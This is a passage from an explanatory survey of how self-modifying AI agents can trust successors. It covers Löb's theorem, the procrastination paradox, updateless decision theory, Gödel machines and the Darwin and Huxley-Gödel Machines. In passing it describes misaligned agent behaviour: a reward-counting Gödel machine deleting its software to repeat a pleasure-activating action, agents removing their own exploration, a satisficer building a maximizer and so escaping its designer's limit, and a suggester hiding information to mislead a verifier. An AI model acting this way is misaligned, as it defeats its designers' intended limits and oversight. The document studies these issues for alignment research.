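But the agent would approve successors without any view about what they will achieve, so it couldn't compare building a helper with spending the money on something else. It would approve a helper that can never find a proof and so never writes anything. It also wouldn't consider the effects of building a helper, so switching on one that followed all the rules could still overload a hospital's power supply. The designer could add a rule about power supplies, but another rule might still be missing. The earlier problems with split standards, such as the device on the workbench,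 would also return.

### Leaving the goal to the next agent

An agent that trusts its successors too easily can fail in another way. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate it with an agent that wants a button pressed but doesn't care when. The register problem works just as well. Suppose the agent already knows the right pair, and the $20 prize has no deadline and never loses value. Each day, the agent can write the pair or leave everything, including its own code, as it is. It reasons like this:

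"Suppose I wait. Tomorrow I will either write the pair or find a proof that it will get written even if I wait again. My proofs are always right. So the pair will get written in either case, and I can wait."

The next day the agent is in the same position and reasons the same way, so it waits every day and never earns the $20. This problem is called the procrastination paradox. As with FairBot, the proof affects what the agent does, but here it leads the agent to skip the action that would make the proof's conclusion true.

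An agent that uses ordinary set theory can't assume that its proofs are always right, so it fails to prove that waiting is fine and writes the pair. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as the way set theory solves the procrastination paradox. A repair that lets the agent trust its successors more has to avoid bringing the paradox back.

The repairs differ in this respect:

| Design | What happens to the pair |
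|---|---|
| Each successor uses a weaker theory, starting from T7 | An agent can leave the job to the next one, but the agent with T0 cannot, so the pair gets written by day 8 |
| Each theory trusts the next, on the condition about ZF | Every agent can leave the job to the next one, so the pair may never get written |
| Sound theories that trust each other only about "for every time t" claims | "The pair will get written at some time" is not such a claim, so an agent can't use this trust to justify waiting |
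| Parametric polymorphism, with the goal "the pair gets written within κ steps" | κ might be 0, in which case waiting fails, so the agent can't prove that waiting is fine and writes the pair |

The theories with the condition about ZF allow endless waiting because they are consistent but not sound. An agent can prove that somebody will write the pair without ever reaching a contradiction, even though nobody writes it on any ordinary day. For this reason, Yudkowsky calls the result about nonstandard models the Procrastination Theorem in his note.

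The paradox also arises outside formal proofs. The Alignment Forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* reproduces it with agents that consult an imaginary device, called a reflective oracle, about what other agents with the same device will do. For every agent in the series, the oracle can consistently assign probability 1 to "this agent or a later one will press the button", even though no agent ever presses it.

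One commenter on the post compares this to a proof by induction with no base case, since each agent's success depends only on the next agent's. If the universe is finite, or if the first agent builds in a countdown, some agent will have no successor to rely on and will press the button.

Other commenters find it hard to take the paradox seriously, because it requires an infinite future and many good methods of reasoning fail in infinite problems. A deadline on day 100 would supply the missing base case. Discounting would also help, because if the prize shrinks by 10% a day, waiting even one day costs the agent at least $2, and a proof that the pair will get written *eventually* no longer justifies the delay. The post mentions a similar suggestion, to consider only utility functions in which very late acts make little difference.

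The commenters' objection seems right about any particular job with a deadline. But even in the infinite case, a person can immediately see that somebody has to press the button, while the agent's reasoning leads it to the wrong answer. A designer would want to know which step is wrong before relying on the same reasoning elsewhere. The faulty step is the general trust in later proofs, which line 2 of the original argument depends on.

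### Proof as a model of reasoning

Real AI systems seldom prove anything before they act. Fallenstein and Soares agree that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they study it for two reasons. First, it is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, and they think a self-improving AI is likely to use some form of it whenever it needs very high confidence in a property of its next version. Second, they expect similar problems of self-reference in systems that don't use proofs. They cite a system that uses probabilities instead of proofs, where the procrastination paradox returns in almost the same form.

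It is less clear how far the Löbian obstacle extends. Demski and colleagues recount that Stuart Armstrong noted it doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the obstacle and requires only approximate trust in the successor over a limited period.

A version of Löb's theorem still holds when proofs are limited in length. Levine describes this bounded version, which a FairBot that searches only for proofs up to a certain length can use to cooperate with its copy. Nobody yet has a good general answer to how much longer the proof of φ may have to be than the proof of "if φ is provable, then φ", so it is hard to say at what size the theorem starts to matter for a program with a fixed amount of computing time.

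In the abstract of their 2015 MIRI report, Fallenstein and Soares say that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They use proofs because these seem to be the best formal model of abstract reasoning currently available, and they say only that the work may lead to insights for more realistic approaches.

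## Replacing proof with expected utility

An agent that can't prove its successor's reasoning sound might still think it very likely to be sound. It could then approve the successor because it expects good results on average. This gets rid of the Löbian obstacle, but it gives up a useful property of proofs, that new facts can't overturn them.

### A coin that somebody has seen

If an agent has proved from what it knows that an act is safe, the proof stays valid whatever the agent learns later, because adding premises to a valid argument leaves it valid. An expected value, however, can change with every new fact. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper gives the example of an agent that takes any act with an expected value of at least $20. One act pays $50 if a fair coin has landed heads and $10 if it has landed tails. Its expected value is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 10, or $30 (the paper prints $25),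 so the agent takes it. If the agent had first seen that the coin was tails, it would have refused.

Fallenstein and Soares's design splits the agent into an untrusted suggester and a verifier. If the verifier checks proofs, a suggester that hides information can only make the agent miss opportunities, but if the verifier checks expected utility, hidden information can do more harm. For example, a suggester that has seen the coin can propose the act only on tails. The verifier calculates an expected payoff of $30 each time and accepts, but the agent gets only $10 each time it acts.

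The verifier has overlooked that the suggester's proposal is evidence about the coin. Suppose the verifier assigns probability q to the suggester proposing the act however the coin lands, and probability 1 − q to the suggester proposing it only on tails. After a proposal, the probability of heads is q/(1 + q), and the act is worth 10 + 40q/(1 + q) dollars. This reaches $20 only if q is at least one third. The verifier must therefore estimate the suggester's honesty, which it did not need to do when it only checked proofs.

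Yudkowsky and Herreshoff fix this by requiring the successor to observe every uncertain quantity before it acts. It looks at the coin and takes the action only if the coin landed heads, so the parent can trust it without knowing the result. This doesn't help with a coin that somebody will flip next week. Their system also can't hold a prior probability, because it never retracts anything. An agent that had accepted 0.7 as the probability of heads and then saw heads would also have to accept 1, and so conclude that 0.7 = 1.

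A parent usually has good reason to want a better-informed successor. If doing nothing pays $20 and the act pays $50 or $10 depending on a fair coin, always taking the act averages $30. A successor that looks at the coin first can take the act only when it pays $50 and otherwise do nothing, which averages $35. The danger in the coin example comes from giving the extra information to something that doesn't share the parent's goal.

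### Löb's theorem without proofs

A probabilistic version of Löb's theorem would replace "provable" with, say, "at least 90% probable". Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that this version is false. To see why, let φ again be "3 times 5 is 12".

1. The agent can prove that φ is false, so it is certain of "not φ".
2. It knows that its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1, so it can prove that its probability for φ is below 90%.
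3. "φ is at least 90% probable" is therefore false. A false statement implies anything, so the agent can prove "if φ is at least 90% probable, then φ".
4. If Löb's theorem held for probabilities, the agent could now prove that 3 times 5 is 12, which it has already disproved.

Peano arithmetic gets stuck at step 2, because ruling out a proof of φ would amount to proving its own consistency.

The argument assumes that an agent can know its own probabilities, an assumption that needs care. The sentence "my probability for this sentence is below 30%" is true if the agent gives it 29% and false if the agent gives it 30%. An agent that knew its own probabilities exactly could not settle on any number for it.

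Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way round this in a paper whose draft MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced. The announcement describes the result as a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive formal language can't define its own truth. Their reflection principle applies to every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

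a < P(φ) < b ⇒ P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1

The P inside the brackets is the agent's own symbol for its probabilities. The agent therefore knows each of its probabilities to any desired precision, but never exactly. It gives the troublesome sentence a probability of 30%, is certain that this probability lies between 29.99% and 30.01%, and thinks there is a 30% chance that it is slightly under 30%.

Some difficulty remains because the principle describes the agent from outside. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, an impossibility result on the Alignment Forum, shows that the agent can't assign any positive probability to the claim that it is both coherent and satisfies a version of the principle that it could state for itself. Demski and colleagues also point out that the construction isn't computationally feasible.

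Losing Löb's theorem also has a drawback, because FairBot's cooperation with its copy depended on the theorem. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* notes that such results don't carry over directly to agents that use probabilities. It looks for a replacement in the Payor Lemma, which supports a similar kind of cooperation without Löb's theorem.

### Paying up after losing the toss

Armstrong's observation removes an objection to self-trust but doesn't show that any agent will trust itself. Demski and colleagues try to show that some agents will. In their sense, an agent trusts another if it does not prefer to modify it, which is a weaker requirement than a proof about every act the successor takes. A parent can therefore trust a mediocre successor if every available modification would make it worse.

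Even so, most expected-utility agents fail the test. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor named Omega flips a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the flip, an agent that would pay on heads can expect to gain 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10, or $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses $10, so an agent that updates on what it sees will refuse. Before the flip, the same agent would therefore prefer to rewrite itself into one that pays.

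Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it saw anything, so it pays without needing to rewrite itself. An updateless agent is a natural candidate for an agent that tiles, but according to Demski and colleagues, nobody had published a tiling theorem for UDT.

UDT has two versions. In the notation below, π\* is the agent's actual policy, u is utility, and E is an expectation calculated from the agent's prior beliefs. "π\*(o) = a" means "I do a when I observe o", and "argmax" means the option with the highest value.

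- UDT 1.1: π\* = argmax over policies π of E[u | π\* = π]
- UDT 1.0: π\*(o) = argmax over acts a of E[u | π\*(o) = a]

UDT 1.1 picks an entire policy, while UDT 1.0 picks one response at a time. The difference matters when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button. Somebody then erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is the second round, and asks it to press again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for a mixture. UDT 1.1 compares the four policies and chooses green twice. UDT 1.0 considers each press separately. If it assigns probability r to pressing red in the other round, red has an expected value of 5r dollars and green has 10(1 − r), so it presses red whenever r is above two thirds.

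### The one-choice theorem

The theorem for UDT 1.1 needs a single assumption, Policy Fairness. Recall that a policy's effective version, eff(π), has the same outward behaviour with all the self-modification taken out. The assumption is that only this behaviour affects utility:

if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E[u | π\* = π₁] = E[u | π\* = π₂]

An environment that penalizes an agent for walking east is fair in this sense, since the agent can walk west, but one that penalizes it for being written in C++ is unfair. Some such assumption seems unavoidable, because an environment could otherwise penalize agents for not modifying themselves. Omohundro describes an agent that adds a desire for retribution to its goal in order to deter a thief. If the thief reacts to what the agent would do, the situation is fair, and an updateless agent can deter the thief with a policy of retaliation, without changing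 its goal. If the thief reads the stored goal and ignores the policy, the situation is unfair and the theorem doesn't apply.

Theorem 1 states that under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. Take any policy that includes self-modification. Its effective version has the same value by the assumption and contains no self-modification, so the agent can do equally well without any. (It might still modify itself in a tie.)

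This theorem is nominally about trust, but the agent makes a single choice that settles its response to everything it could observe, so it has no later decisions to trust. Such an agent is also impractical, since even ten on-off sensors allow far too many policies to compare. Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying for both reasons and look for one that respects the Vingean principle.

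### Good policies made of good acts

UDT 1.0 leaves later choices open, so it has something to trust. But it can fall into the trap with the buttons, where it would gladly rewrite itself to press green. Theorem 2 excludes such traps by adding an assumption called Policy Coordination. For every policy π and every observation o,

if E[u | π\* = π] ≥ E[u | π\* = the actual policy], then E[u | π\*(o) = π(o)] ≥ E[u | π\*(o) = the actual act]

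If some policy is at least as good overall as the one the agent follows, each act in that policy must also look at least as good when the agent considers that act alone. The button game violates this condition when r is above two thirds, because pressing green twice is the best policy but pressing green once looks worse than pressing red.

Under both assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying act. Suppose it did at some observation. Policy Fairness implies that the effective version of its policy would be equally good overall. Policy Coordination then implies that the effective version's unmodifying act at that observation would look at least as good as the self-modifying one, which contradicts the supposition.

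The proof is valid, but it depends almost entirely on the second assumption, Policy Coordination. An agent wants to rewrite itself when its separate choices don't add up to a good policy, and Policy Coordination stipulates that they always do. Demski and colleagues call it "bold and unjustifiable". The assumption doesn't explain how an agent could examine its own decision procedure and find a reason to rely on it.

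### Faith in a choice not yet made

Theorem 3 tries to give such an account. It concerns an agent that observes o now and will have to respond to another observation ō, and it uses two descriptions of the later act. Let J be "whichever act at ō belongs to the best pair of acts for o and ō", and let S be "whichever act at ō looks best on its own". The agent can reason with these descriptions before it knows which acts they pick out. The theorem has five assumptions:

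- *Limited Self-Modification.* A self-modifying act m fixes the response to exactly one other observation: on ō, do ā. The act ā can't itself be a self-modification.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness.* Making the modification is worth the same as pretending to make it (m̂) and then doing ā anyway: E[u | π\*(o) = m] = E[u | π\*(o) = m̂ and π\*(ō) = ā].
- *Faith in Joint Argmax.* Leaving the later act to J is worth at least as much as naming the best pair outright: max over a of E[u | π\*(o) = a and π\*(ō) = J] ≥ max over a and b of E[u | π\*(o) = a and π\*(ō) = b].
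- *Action Coordination.* The agent is certain that the two descriptions pick out the same act: P(S = J) = 1.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure.* The agent is certain that it will do whatever looks best on its own: P(π\*(ō) = S) = 1.

For example, a delivery robot decides in the morning how far to charge its battery and in the afternoon which round to drive. It expects to earn:

| | Short round | Long round |
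|---|---|---|
| Full charge | $12 | $20 |
| Half charge | $9 | $15 |

In the morning the robot could also charge fully and solder its own circuits so that it has to take the long round. The following proof shows that it has no reason to do so.

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, soldering is worth the same as charging fully and taking the long round anyway, which is $20. No pair in the table is worth more.
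2. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the robot expects at least $20 from charging fully and leaving the afternoon to J.
3. By Action Coordination, it can replace J with S.
4. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, it already knows that it will do S, so charging fully is worth at least $20 with nothing soldered.

The robot trusts its afternoon choice because of how it will make that choice, as the Vingean principle requires. It never has to work out that S is the long round.

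The assumption is strong in step 2. Four numbers are easy to compare, but suppose they are among billions and the robot won't have time to compare them all until the afternoon. In the morning, it might give each round a 50% chance of being J. It would then value charging fully and leaving the afternoon open at 0.5 × $12 + 0.5 × $20 = $16, and soldering at $20. It would therefore solder, even though it would have taken the long round anyway.

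To satisfy the assumption, the robot must value the unknown choice at the full $20. Knowing in the abstract that it will choose well isn't enough. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing which move it is, and they say the assumption almost violates the Vingean principle. Deep Blue's programmers, by contrast, could expect it to play well without putting an exact value on a move they hadn't seen.

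The assumption also sets no upper limit on what the agent expects from its later choice. A robot that expected $25 from its afternoon choice, more than any pair in the table is worth, would still satisfy it. An agent that overestimates its own judgement therefore trusts itself just as the theorem describes.

### One response at a time

Demski and colleagues call the restrictions on self-modification severe. The theorem covers a change to an agent's response in one situation. Because the agent's memory counts as part of what it observes, it may never encounter that exact situation again. Real edits are rarely so narrow. For an agent with ten on-off sensors and no memory, rewriting one routine could change the response in all 1,024 situations. The theorem also requires that the modification work with certainty and not depend on the current policy.

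Demski and colleagues expect that later theorems can loosen the limit of one response considerably. They think some limit will remain for agents that learn, because an agent can't find out from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good when, at any finite time, it has seen only some of the consequences. For example, the successor that presses its button for 917 steps and never again still has a flawless record at step 900.

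Demski has since relaxed the requirement of certainty. *Understanding Trust project update* (Demski, 2026) describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, which has no special class of self-modifying acts. The agent believes every act has some chance of disrupting its computation. This is closer to the situation of a physical robot, which might damage its circuits by driving over a kerb. Demski considers the paper an incremental improvement. Notes posted by abramdemski (2025) trace it to a suggestion from the mathematician Scott Garrabrant that different instances of an updateless agent could communicate with one another.

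A more important limitation for self-improvement is that these theorems show when an agent will leave itself unchanged, but not which changes it should make. In the model, no change could be an improvement by the agent's own standards, because the agent already picks the option with the highest expected utility and fairness excludes any reward for thinking differently, such as a lower electricity bill from faster arithmetic. The theorems are better suited to a designer who wants an AI to keep its safeguards, which is the use that Demski and colleagues emphasise. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a profile for a research training programme, presents self-trust as the simpler starting case for asking when people can justifiably trust an AI, and acknowledges "fundamental unknowns" in how to build such an argument.

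### A market in unproved claims

The robot had trouble in the morning because it hadn't finished thinking. Ordinary probability theory treats an agent as irrational unless it has drawn every logical consequence of what it knows. The usual argument for this standard is that a bookmaker could exploit an agent that falls short of it. Suppose an agent gives a 25% chance to "2 and 6 is the right pair" because it hasn't multiplied yet. It would sell, for 25 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. A bookmaker who has done the multiplication and knows the claim is true can buy the ticket and gain 75 cents for certain.

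Logical induction, a framework that Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, sets a lower standard. It treats an agent's probabilities as prices in a market for claims, including unsettled mathematical ones. Individual prices may be wrong for a while, but no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If the market kept pricing true multiplications at 25 cents, a trader with a calculator could make such profits by buying them, so the prices have to improve.

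Under this framework, the robot could learn to trust its afternoon choice instead of assuming that it will be good. Suppose that on thousands of days this choice has earned the highest figure in the table, yet every morning the robot values it at $16. A trader could buy at $16 and collect $20 each day, so the morning price would have to rise towards $20, even on days when the robot has no time to compare the options. The framework also supports some of the reasoning about one's own beliefs that Theorem 3 relies on.

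Combining logical induction with an updateless agent is harder, and an earlier attempt by Demski and Martín Soto produced no tiling theorem. One problem is that an updateless agent acts on its prior, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so an agent that committed itself based on the earliest ones would make nonsensical commitments.

The remedy would be an agent that uses what it works out later unless it has a particular reason not to. Demski and colleagues illustrate this by giving Omega a biased coin, with every bias equally likely at first, and letting the agent watch some practice flips. If the agent's probability of heads is then h, paying is worth 100(1 − h) − 10h dollars, which is positive only when h is below 10/11. After 29 heads in 30 flips, h is 30/32, so paying would lose about $3 on average. The agent should use these flips and refuse if Omega predicts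 what it would do after seeing them, but ignore them and pay if Omega averages over all the flips the agent might have seen. An updateless agent therefore already uses empirical evidence in the right cases. Nobody yet knows how to get the same behaviour for conclusions an agent reaches by thinking, partly because it's unclear what should count as an "observation" there.

One candidate is the agent's complete list of beliefs at a given time. But that list is longer than any sentence to which the agent has given a probability, so the agent has no probabilities for which list it will have tomorrow. Sam Eisenstat proposed a way to fill in the missing probabilities, so that today's probability for a claim equals the average of the probabilities the agent might have tomorrow. If it thinks it is equally likely to end up at 90% or 30%, it should be at 60% now. But an agent can satisfy Eisenstat's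 conditions by being certain that none of its beliefs will change, which is wrong for an agent that is still thinking. Demski and colleagues suggest further conditions and conjecture that some version of them will lead to a more realistic theorem.

### Errors that shrink on average

An unsigned draft from 2026, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, attempts such a theorem. It begins by letting Faith in Joint Argmax fail by an amount ε. The agent may value its unknown later choice at up to ε less than the best pair is worth. The conclusion then becomes

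E[u | π\*(o) = m] ≤ max over a of E[u | π\*(o) = a] + ε

where a ranges over acts that modify nothing. The proof uses the weakened assumption only once, and the later steps are exact equalities, so the error passes into the result without growing. For the robot that valued its afternoon choice at $16, ε is 4. It might spend up to $4 on soldering that it doesn't need, but no more. Further terms cover agents that are slightly unsure of their own decision procedure or of whether S and J agree.

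A reader can easily check this part by hand without trusting whoever wrote it. The draft's next argument, that a learning agent's errors shrink, requires more trust. It uses a design by Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer, in which each hypothesis pairs a recommended act with a predicted reward, and the agent judges each hypothesis by its record. The average of the errors up to time T tends to zero as T grows, under the draft's conditions. But the proofs also rely on the conditions that Demski and colleagues only conjectured would be enough.

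An average error can tend to zero while large errors continue forever. If the robot misjudges by $4 on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, its average error after 1,000 days is 1.6 cents, but the $4 errors never stop. Such rare errors hardly matter when the robot is choosing delivery rounds, but they matter a great deal in self-modification, where a single one can be enough to install a permanent fault.

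The draft also has to exclude some beliefs that would lead an agent to choose a worse act. In the robot's table, a full charge is better than a half charge whichever round follows. But suppose the robot believes that it will take the short round if it charges fully and the long round if it doesn't. A full charge then looks worth $12 and a half charge $15, so the robot charges halfway. One version of the theorem assumes that the agent's probabilities for its later act don't depend on its earlier one. Another requires only that the act the agent actually takes be the best one whatever it does later, but the agent may then end up with a plan that isn't the best available.

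A further version drops these assumptions and has the agent explore instead, trying every combination of acts infinitely often but in a shrinking fraction of its decisions. Fairness makes this less risky, because the robot can learn what soldering would achieve by charging fully and then choosing the long round, without irreversibly changing its circuits. In the register problem, however, the agent would have to keep writing wrong pairs forever, though less and less often, and each would cost $1,000. The agent would also have to stay committed to exploring. The draft assumes it will, although Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent may remove its own exploration.

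All of these versions keep the limit of one response per modification, and they assume that the modified agent keeps the same system of beliefs. A more capable successor would probably have its own, so the same claims would have two sets of prices. The draft leaves open how the parent should value choices that its successor makes using different prices from its own.

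## Accepting a change when the best one cannot be found

Even an agent that could evaluate any successor would have time to examine only a few. There are about 10^301 different programs of 1,000 bits, and most useful programs are far longer. The agent therefore needs a rule for which proposals to accept and when to stop waiting for a better one.

### Three rules for accepting a plan

A maximizer takes the act with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer takes any act that clears its threshold. A meliorizer keeps its current plan until it finds one it judges better, then switches and continues searching.

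In the earlier coin example, doing nothing pays $20, betting averages $30, and looking at the coin before deciding averages $35. A satisficer with a threshold of $20 will accept whichever of these it considers first. The maximiser compares all three and chooses to look at the coin. The meliorizer starts by doing nothing, switches to the bet if it thinks of betting before looking, and switches again when it thinks of looking.

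The maximiser clearly does best when there are only three plans to compare, but with 10^301 programs it never finishes comparing. It could compare only the programs it has thought of so far, but then it has to decide how long to keep adding to the list.

A satisficer can stop searching if its threshold is sensible. With a threshold of $36, the agent in the example would search forever, and with $20 it may settle for doing nothing. To set a good threshold, the designer has to know roughly what is achievable, and often nobody knows this for a new problem.

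A satisficer can also build a maximiser, and the cost of building can push it to do so. Suppose any helper costs $1 to build. A helper with the same $20 threshold guarantees only $19 after that cost, so the parent can't approve it on that guarantee alone. The parent could approve a helper with a threshold of $21, but that helper would need any helper it built to have a threshold of $22. A maximiser is easier to approve. If the parent knows of one plan worth $21 that the maximiser will consider, whatever the maximiser chooses will be worth at least $21 by the same beliefs. A designer who chose satisficing to limit how hard an AI pursues its goal might therefore lose that limit as soon as the AI builds a successor.

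A meliorizer needs no threshold, but it can get stuck. Suppose an agent that knows no algebra works on a scratch copy of the two registers, where wrong numbers do no harm. It scores each pair by its error, the distance of the sum from 8 plus the distance of the product from 12. At each step it changes one register by 1, choosing the change that reduces the error most. Starting from 0 and 0, it reaches 3 and 4, with a sum of 7, a product of 12 and an error of 1. Every neighbouring pair has a larger error, so an agent that accepts only improvements stays there. The right pair, 2 and 6, is only three steps away, but even the route with the smallest errors goes through 3 and 5 and then 2 and 5, which both have an error of 3.

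### The Gödel machine

An agent could avoid settling too early by comparing each proposal with everything it might find later. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical machine that does this. Its initial software has one part that deals with the environment, perhaps badly, and another that searches for proofs that some rewrite would be useful. The machine can rewrite both parts.

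The machine's utility function is typically the total reward it expects over the rest of its life:

u(s, Env) = E[r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

Here s is the machine's state, Env is the state of its environment, r(t) is the reward signal the machine receives at step t, and T is the last step. A designer can instead use any function that can be written formally, such as one that scores the worst case rather than the average.

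The machine also has axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial program, the resources each operation uses, and whatever its designer knows about the environment. It can therefore prove theorems about its own future behaviour.

The proof searcher runs short programs that write proofs. In each phase i, a program with prior probability P can run for up to 2^i × P steps. For a program with a prior probability of 1/1,024, the limit is one step in phase 10 and 1,024 steps in phase 20. Simple programs get most of the computing time, but every program that halts eventually gets enough to finish.

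One of these programs may propose a rewrite, which Schmidhuber calls a switchprog. The machine runs it only after finding a proof of a *target theorem*:

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

If the switchbit is 1 at time t₁, the switchprog takes over; otherwise, the machine carries on as before and keeps searching for other rewrites. The theorem refers to a particular future time, t₁, because checking a proof takes time, and the machine has to confirm that it can still set the switchbit before then.

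The proof only has to show which side is larger. For example, the machine might prove that doubling a routine's speed is worth the moment it takes to install the new version, without calculating how much reward it will earn in its lifetime.

According to Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, if the axioms are consistent, starting any switchprog that the machine accepts has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another. This is because the right-hand side of the target theorem includes the effect of every rewrite that the searcher might find later. If those rewrites made waiting better, the target theorem would be false, and the machine could not prove it.

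That last step needs more than consistency, because consistent axioms can still prove something false. If an axiom misdescribes the environment, the machine may install a harmful rewrite even though its proof is valid. "Globally optimal" is also relative to the machine's searcher. A machine with a very poor searcher could correctly prove that waiting was worthless, and then install the first slight improvement it found.

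Schmidhuber argues that the machine won't adopt a "bogus" utility function that promises enormous rewards, because it has to prove that any new function is better according to its present one.

But in the standard version, the present utility function counts reward signals, and the rule does nothing to keep those signals connected to anything a person wanted. Schmidhuber mentions environments in which the most rewarding policy is to repeat one "pleasure center-activating" action as fast as possible. In such an environment, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

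### The asteroid

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper uses an example to show why it is hard to decide when to accept a rewrite. Suppose an asteroid will kill all 7 billion people on Earth, and the agent's current program would save none of them. The agent finds a program that would save 1,000. Switching to it is better than keeping the current program, unless the agent expects to find a better one later. The agent can't yet describe that better program, because describing it would mean already having found it.

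A meliorizer that compares only the two programs will swap. The 2006 version of Schmidhuber's paper predates this example, but its Gödel machine handles it well because it compares swapping with continued search. If further search has more than a one-in-seven-million chance of finding a way to save everyone, continuing to search saves more than 1,000 lives on average. The target theorem is then false, so a machine with true axioms cannot prove it and keeps searching.

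The machine can often accept the first plan and keep searching. Schmidhuber describes an agent that finds its fridge empty at 8 p.m., when the shops close at 8:30. It has no time to plan the best route, but it can prove that leaving now is better than going hungry, and work out the details on the way. This example relaxes the target theorem by replacing > with ≥, so the machine accepts any rewrite it can prove is no worse than waiting. Similarly, a program that moved 1,000 people into a deep shelter could leave the proof searcher running, and the machine might still find a way to divert the asteroid.

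The decision is difficult when the first plan uses up something a better plan would need, such as the only rocket. Before launching, the machine has to prove that continued search is worth less than 1,000 lives. The expectation in its utility function averages over what the environment might do, but what the searcher will find depends largely on a calculation the machine hasn't finished. Ordinary probability theory gives no useful probabilities for the result of that calculation, though logical induction is one attempt to supply them. Simulating the searcher would generally take as long as running it.

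Without a proof, the machine keeps searching, perhaps until the asteroid hits. Shortly before the last possible launch, it might prove that too few steps remain to find and check another plan. If it found this proof in time, it would launch and save the 1,000, which seems quite reasonable.

The global optimality theorem protects the machine from swapping its code too early but doesn't guarantee that it will ever swap. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove, but says that humans can't do much without a proof either. That comparison is too strong, since engineers constantly make useful changes that they couldn't prove beneficial. He also argues that one proof covers all the later rewrites that a change makes possible. This is true if the machine has such a proof, but Löb's theorem makes the proof hard to get when the rewrite installs a new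 searcher as strong as the old one.

### Testing in place of proof

Schmidhuber had already used a less demanding rule in practical systems. His success-story algorithm lets a program modify itself and from time to time undoes modifications that have not led to a lasting increase in the rate of reward. The system judges a change after trying it, so it doesn't need a proof in advance.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system based on tests for agents that write software. They argue that formal proof is not feasible for changes to such agents. For example, a new tool for running tests may help an agent in one setup and hinder it in another, and the practical way to find out is to try it.

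Their system starts with a single agent, made of a language model and a program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The model stays fixed, and the agent rewrites only the program around it. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and adds it to a copy of its code.
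3. The system tests the resulting child on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

A child can join the archive even if it scores worse than its parent, so this is not meliorizing. The scores mainly affect the choice of parents. Every agent in the archive has some chance of being picked, which rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. Suppose, for simplicity, that the system divides each score by one plus the number of children. An agent with a score of 50% and four children gets a weight of 10, while one with a score of 40% and no children gets 40, so the weaker agent is four times as likely to become the next parent.

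After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it was given from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 20% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed. When the starting agent wrote all the modifications, progress soon tapered off. When the system kept only the latest working agent, one bad modification made later improvements harder.

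Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored below their parents. A strict meliorizer, which accepts only improvements, would have rejected those two changes and lost the later agents built on them. In the scratch registers, an archive would similarly keep 3 and 5 available after the agent had found 3 and 4.

The gains partly carried over to other tasks and models. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used in its evolution, and its features also helped when the researchers switched to another language model. But the Polyglot figures suggest that some of the apparent gain came from choosing agents by their scores on a small sample. In a separate search that used 50 Polyglot tasks, performance on those tasks rose 24 points, from 14% to 38%. The gain on the full benchmark was only 16.5 points, and the starting agent had scored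 about the same on both.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

A good parent is an agent whose descendants will perform well, but *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's benchmark score on programming tasks is a poor guide to this. In two earlier systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent, the measures used to choose parents had correlations of only 0.27 to 0.44 with the long-term success of an agent's descendants. The Self-Improving Coding Agent, as *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes it, promotes its best-scoring agent to make the next modification.

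The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by its clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. It adds up the tests passed by everyone in the clade and divides by the number of tests they took. Suppose each agent below takes ten tests:

| | Own score | Scores of three children | Clade score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 6 | 3, 3, 3 | 15 of 40, or 37.5% |
| Agent B | 4 | 7, 7, 7 | 25 of 40, or 62.5% |

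A would be the better parent if only an agent's own score counted, but B has the higher clade score. The machine draws a random value for each agent from the range that the results make plausible, and modifies the agent with the highest draw. It doesn't just pick the agent with the highest clade score, because an agent with few tests may have been unlucky. New agents have wide ranges, so they have some chance of being chosen.

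The clade score correlated with long-term success at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. On SWE-bench, the machine found an agent that solved 56.67% of the tasks, compared with 53.33% and 50% for the two older systems, and it used less than half the processor time of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

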